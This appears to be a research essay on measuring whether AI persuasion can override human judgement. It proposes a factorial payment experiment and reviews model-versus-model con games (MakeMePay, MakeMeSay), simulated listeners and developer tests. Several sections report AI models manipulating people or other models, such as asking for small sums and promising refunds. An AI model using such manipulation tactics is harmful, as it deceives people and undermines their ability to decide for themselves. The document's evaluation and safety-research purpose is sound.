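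If there is a threshold beyond which people can no longer question what a chatbot tells them, these conversations suggest it may be much lower for some people than for others. Suppose one person in 1,000 is so susceptible that an AI moves them by 80 points, while everyone else is unaffected. The average effect would be 0.08 points. In an experiment with 5,000 people split into two equal groups, only two or three susceptible people would talk to the AI. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, so the researchers would report no effect.

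The length of contact may matter too, although the evidence is mixed. Conversations that distorted reality tended to escalate, but those where people handed over their moral judgements or decisions were mostly stable. The study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over several months. If a susceptible person gives way only after 50 hours with a chatbot, a ten-minute experiment won't detect the effect, however many people take part.

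## What an evaluation would have to measure

An AI overrides people's judgement if it persuades them however much they resist and whatever reasons they have to refuse. Researchers could therefore test for override by making the AI more persuasive and measuring whether its success rate still differs between people who resist more and those who resist less, and between people with strong reasons to refuse and those with weak ones. Both differences should disappear if the AI overrides judgement.

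### Two signs of override

The preparation gap is the difference in the AI's success between listeners who have prepared to resist and listeners who haven't. The merit gap is the difference between its success with good cases and with bad ones. If an AI can override judgement, both gaps should close as it gets stronger, while nearly everyone agrees with it. The high agreement rate is necessary because an AI that everyone ignores would also show no gaps.

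One gap can close without the other for harmless reasons. Training makes no difference when the AI argues that 2 + 2 = 4, because everyone already agrees. The merit gap can close when a persuader invents evidence that listeners have no chance to check, as roughly happened when GPT-4o argued for and against conspiracy theories. Both gaps therefore have to close in the same experiment, and listeners must have enough information to recognize a bad case.

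### An experiment that could find them

A suitable experiment would be factorial, meaning it varies several things at once and tests every combination. The following design is hypothetical, but most of its parts come from real studies.

Each participant gets a £10 bonus and chooses whether to keep it or give it to a charity of their choice. The money then goes to the recipient through one of two payment plans, one that delivers the full £10 and one that delivers £7 after fees. The terms are on the screen, but working out which plan is better takes a minute or two. Asking people who should get the money avoids the problem with OpenAI's phrase "natural interest", because someone who gives the bonus away still wants all of it to arrive.

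A computer randomly assigns the persuader to argue for the better plan or the worse one. The claim that the assigned plan delivers more is true if that plan is the better one, and accepting the claim then serves the listener's stated interest; otherwise the claim is false and accepting it damages that interest.

Participants are divided among three levels of persuader strength: a neutral chat, an AI with limits on how fast and how long its replies can be, and the same AI without limits. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that such limits reduced AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points. Limiting one model keeps its knowledge and style much the same, whereas two models may differ in many ways. But 4.2 points is a narrow range, so researchers would also want older and newer models, or a model with a reward model choosing its replies. They should check on an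 unrelated topic that the supposedly stronger persuader is in fact stronger.

Half of the participants prepare, and the other half watch a video of the same length on the history of AI, as the control group did in the LLMimic study. The preparation should be the best researchers can devise. It might include a warning, practice against the same AI, and permission to use a calculator or phone a friend. If researchers tested only a short warning and it stopped working against a stronger AI, better preparation might still have helped.

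Three levels of strength, two of preparation and two of merit make twelve groups. In each group, researchers record four things:

- how strongly people believe that the persuader's plan delivers more, from 0 to 100
- which plan they choose, since the worse one costs £3
- whether they leave the conversation early
- whether they stand by their choice two weeks later, after seeing the persuader's instructions and the correct sums

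The analysis has to include people who leave the conversation early. Suppose 400 of 1,000 prepared listeners leave and choose the better plan, while 588 of the 600 who stay choose the worse one. The AI succeeded with 98% of those who stayed, which looks like override, but with 59% of all 1,000. If only 50 of 1,000 unprepared listeners leave, the same 98% rate among the rest gives 93% overall. Preparation then lowered the AI's overall success rate by 34 points, all by getting more people to leave, and an analysis of only completed conversations would miss this effect. Participants must also get the same pay whether they leave or stay.

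The delayed question is needed because people may be pleased with a choice only until they learn how the persuader got them to make it. Once they see the instructions and the sums, those who chose the better plan should stand by it and those who chose the worse one should want to switch. Researchers should also ask participants for their reasons. Fan and colleagues report that one participant in the LLMimic study explained a decision to pay by saying that the model had promised a refund if things didn't work out. That person was responding to a reason, though a worthless one. Researchers can wait two weeks to correct a false claim about payment plans, but they would have to correct a false claim about medicine immediately.

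### What the results might look like

The table gives invented results for two possible worlds. In one, the AI is a strong persuader but people can resist it, and in the other it overrides their judgement. Each figure is the percentage of people who choose the plan the persuader argues for, or would have argued for in the rows without one.

| Persuader | Case | Resistible, unprepared | Resistible, prepared | Override, unprepared | Override, prepared |
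|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| None | Bad | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slowed AI | Good | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Slowed AI | Bad | 35 | 22 | 35 | 22 |
| Full-speed AI | Good | 96 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Full-speed AI | Bad | 55 | 30 | 98 | 98 |

The two worlds are identical until the AI runs at full speed. If people can resist it at that speed, preparation makes a difference of 25 points when the AI's case is bad, compared with 13 points against the weaker persuader. The gap between good and bad cases also stays large among prepared listeners, at 66 points. In the override columns, where people can't resist, both gaps fall to zero.

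An experiment with only good cases would barely distinguish the two worlds, because preparation makes no difference to those cases in either world. A smaller merit gap also isn't enough to show override. Among unprepared listeners in the resistible world, the gap falls from 70 points with no persuader to 41 with the full-speed AI, but more than 40% of them still refuse the bad plan.

### Showing that a gap has closed

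An ordinary significance test checks whether a gap is larger than chance would easily produce. If the result is not significant, the gap may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. A study with only 30 people per group could therefore miss a real gap and wrongly report override.

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful gap. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest gap they will treat as negligible. They then run two tests, one in each direction, to rule out a gap larger than the margin. In practice, they check that a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

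For a belief rating, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.645)² / margin²

SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. One 1.645 comes from running each test at the 5% level, and the other from requiring 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of showing that the gap is within the margin if the true gap is zero. With an SD of 20 points and a margin of 1 point, n is about 8,700 people per group. It falls to about 2,200 for a margin of 2 points and rises to about 35,000 for a margin of half a point.

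The contest with experts shows how demanding a 1-point margin is. The slowed AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 1.6. The corresponding 90% interval would be about −1.4 to 1.3, so the result would fail the test at a margin of 1 point but pass at a margin of 2.

In the payment experiment, only the four groups that meet the full-speed AI need 8,700 people each. With the other eight, researchers just have to show that gaps exist, so 500 people per group is enough. The total is about 39,000 people, slightly fewer than the 42,357 who took part in the 2025 British experiments. The chance of showing that both gaps have closed would be somewhat below 90%, since each test can fail separately.

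Choosing the margin means deciding how large a gap matters. A gap of 1 percentage point means that preparation still protects one person in every hundred, or half a million people in a country of 50 million adults.

### Ceilings, and people whom the average hides

When nearly everyone says yes, preparation may keep fewer than one person in a hundred from saying yes, even if it works as well as ever. An equivalence test with a margin of 1 percentage point could then treat prepared and unprepared people as equally likely to say yes.

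Researchers can remedy this by making the case worse until people start refusing again. The bad plan could deliver £4 instead of £7, then £1, then nothing. In the yielding model used for the comparison with chess, the persuader with strength 12 used a bad case (g = −4) and won over 99.8% of fairly resistant listeners. With a much worse case (g = −10), the same persuader would win over only half. A finding of override therefore applies only to cases as bad as the ones researchers tested.

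Averages can also hide a few people whom the AI does override. Researchers could look for them by giving each person 20 good cases and 20 bad ones and flagging anyone who accepts nearly all of both. Some people will do so by luck. Someone with a one-half chance of accepting each bad case has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of accepting at least 18 of the 20, so 10,000 such people would include about two false alarms. Researchers would therefore have to use new cases to retest everyone they flagged. People also learn during testing, as they did in the quiz with Claude, so later cases would test more experienced listeners.

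### When one model persuades another

Experiments with tens of thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers often replace the human listener with a second language model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, describes two such tests. In one, MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who has just received an imaginary $100 and been told to use it rationally. GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to pay in 57% of 1,000 conversations, partly by asking for only two or three dollars. OpenAI's deep research system got more money in total, 21% of what the marks had. Counting only whether the mark paid would rank GPT-4.5 above deep research, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about large losses.

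In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another model to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without the other model guessing the word afterwards. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-4o.

Neither game can detect override in its present form. The victim in MakeMeSay has no reason to avoid the word "crate". MakeMePay tests a bad argument, since the con artist has no honest claim to the money, but it has no good argument for comparison and no group of marks who get extra preparation. Adding both would take little work.

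It would still be unclear what the results implied about people. When Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o play the con artist with human participants, 32.4% of those who hadn't done the tutorial agreed to pay. They compared this with OpenAI's 57% and concluded that tests between models may overestimate how easily people give in. But the 57% was GPT-4.5's score. Schmalbach reports in *GPT-4.5* that GPT-4o scored 1% in OpenAI's test. If so, GPT-4o persuaded people about 30 times as often as it persuaded a model. That comparison is also flawed, because the human participants knew the money was imaginary and may have promised it lightly, so the game could overestimate or underestimate how easily people give in.

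Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They tested simulated listeners with a script that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. An ordinary language model playing the listener moved about 8 points further in response to this script than to GPT-5's arguments. On whether governments should be able to censor the internet, one simulated listener hardly moved in response to GPT-5 but moved 89 points in response to the script. People seem to react differently. In the LLMimic study, one reason participants refused the con artist was that it kept repeating itself.

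The choice of simulated listener also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues compared the script with five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The script came second with one type of simulated listener, first with another and last with a third. A simulated listener could also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. One that began almost certain that felons should not regain the vote moved 92 points towards the opposite view, but it didn't move at all when it began almost certain that they should.

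Moore and colleagues designed the listener that ranked the script last. It stores a small network of related beliefs, each with a probability. A language model breaks every message into separate claims, and a fixed rule then nudges the probabilities up or down. An AI judge scored how human-like the conversations were, giving this listener's 81 out of 100, real ones 80, and the ordinary model's about 65. However, the listener was barely more accurate than the other simulations at predicting how particular people's beliefs would change.

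Even a much better simulated listener couldn't establish whether AI persuasion can override human deliberative control, because its designers choose the rule that determines when it gives in. If that rule always leaves some room for refusal, the simulation will never show override, even if it would occur in people. Simulated listeners are more useful for rehearsing the payment experiment, since researchers can run all twelve groups overnight and find out which instructions confuse the persuader. Moore and colleagues also warn that a faithful simulation could help someone develop more effective manipulation.

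### Following belief through a conversation

Moore and colleagues also studied real people, using PersuasionTrace, a platform that collects a new rating from each person after every message from the persuader. In most of the conversations, GPT-5 sent four messages, arguing against whichever side the person leaned towards.

The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two clusters. In one, with 44 people, belief moved by about 4 points on average. In the other, with 40, it moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average, about 23 points, describes neither cluster well. But the split doesn't establish that there are two kinds of listener, because the method they used will divide any group of people into clusters, even if they vary smoothly, and Moore and colleagues say the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall.

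A test of override could measure the merit gap with fewer participants if they rated their belief after each turn, because each participant would provide several comparisons. At a randomly chosen point, the persuader could send a worthless message, such as an argument that contradicts its previous one. If participants are weighing what they read, their belief should stall or fall. If it rises as much as it does after a good message, the quality of the argument has stopped mattering at that point in the conversation.

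Asking people repeatedly can change their answers. Moore and colleagues suspect that people may settle on a rating and stick to it. A question after every message also gives people a moment to reflect, which is a mild form of preparation. Researchers could check for these effects by asking only half of the participants during the conversation.

### What developers and governments test now

OpenAI used to have people rate its models' arguments against those of r/ChangeMyView users. In the *o1 System Card* (2024), the models beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80–90% of the time, and OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for rates above 95%. That is a threshold for arguing better than Reddit users. It can't show whether persuasion overrides deliberative control, because the judges rated arguments and didn't have to change their own minds.

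In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI said it was reconsidering this approach because persuasion in the real world also depends on how content reaches people over time. The influence operations it had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. That April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, contains no persuasion test.

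The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has adapted both of OpenAI's games for Inspect, its library of evaluations. Its version of *Make Me Pay* lets researchers try different models as the con artist and the target. The institute's researchers also helped run the contest with expert humans, which provides much better evidence about people than the games do.

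Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests on the human studies it ran in Britain, the US and India. These studies come closest to the payment experiment because they measure both what participants believe and what they do with small amounts of money. In the policy studies, participants could give up part of a bonus of about £3 to support an invented campaign group. In the finance studies, they could stake another bonus on their chosen investment strategy, believing that the bonus might double or halve.

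These experiments lack the two comparisons needed to show override. None of the listeners were trained before they met the AI, and the choices were deliberately balanced so that neither option was plainly wrong. Akbulut and colleagues also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so they couldn't look up the invented campaign groups. This was a sensible way to keep up the pretence, but it removed one of the best defences people have. A future version could make one fund clearly worse, train half of the participants and let some of them use the internet.

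### What nobody may test

Researchers would learn the most from a case in which persuasion ruins the listener, but inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, as Akbulut and colleagues say. They instead treat small losses as an indicator of harm. Afterwards, participants watch a video explaining what was fake and take a quiz to check that they understood.

Experiments with small stakes don't show what people would do with large ones. Someone who doesn't bother to work out the fees on a £10 bonus may check every line of a mortgage. Researchers can raise the stakes in steps, say from 50p to £5 to £50, and see whether refusals become more common. A steep rise in refusals would be reassuring, but using it to predict what people would do with their life savings would still mean guessing about a range that nobody has measured.

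Researchers can measure how well an AI gets people to act, without trying to harm anyone, by having it ask for donations to a good cause, as when Claude raised money for Save the Children. But people who donate may have excellent reasons to, so even a 100% success rate wouldn't be evidence that the AI had overridden their deliberative control.

Using real decisions is another way to raise the stakes. In one part of Moore and colleagues' study, 106 people brought a choice from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and GPT-5 argued against the option they were leaning towards. People have good reason to think carefully about such choices. But nobody knows which choice is right, so researchers can't divide the cases into good and bad. Someone might also act on the advice, which makes this experiment riskier than one where they could lose £3.

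Volunteers could agree to a more demanding test. Researchers could give each person £200 and a button that would forfeit the money without benefiting anyone. Participants would promise themselves not to press it, and an AI would then have an hour a day for a month to talk them into pressing it. This would be a very bad case, with motivated listeners and far longer contact than in most experiments, and researchers could quietly refund everyone at the end. The test would leave out people who would never volunteer, and an ethics committee would exclude those in a mental health crisis, whose deliberative control may be the easiest to override.

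Studies of real use, such as the study of Claude conversations, include those people and don't artificially limit the stakes. They lack random assignment, but developers could add it by gradually releasing a less agreeable version of a chatbot and choosing at random who gets it first. That would still measure only the chatbots people already use, and a developer couldn't ethically release a more manipulative one for comparison.

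Experiments normally protect participants by letting them stop at any time. That protection assumes that people can still decide to stop, which is the ability an overriding AI would take away. Somebody who hasn't been reading the conversation should therefore end it at a time fixed in advance. Researchers should also begin with weak persuaders and small stakes, and stop if prepared listeners start accepting bad arguments as readily as good ones.
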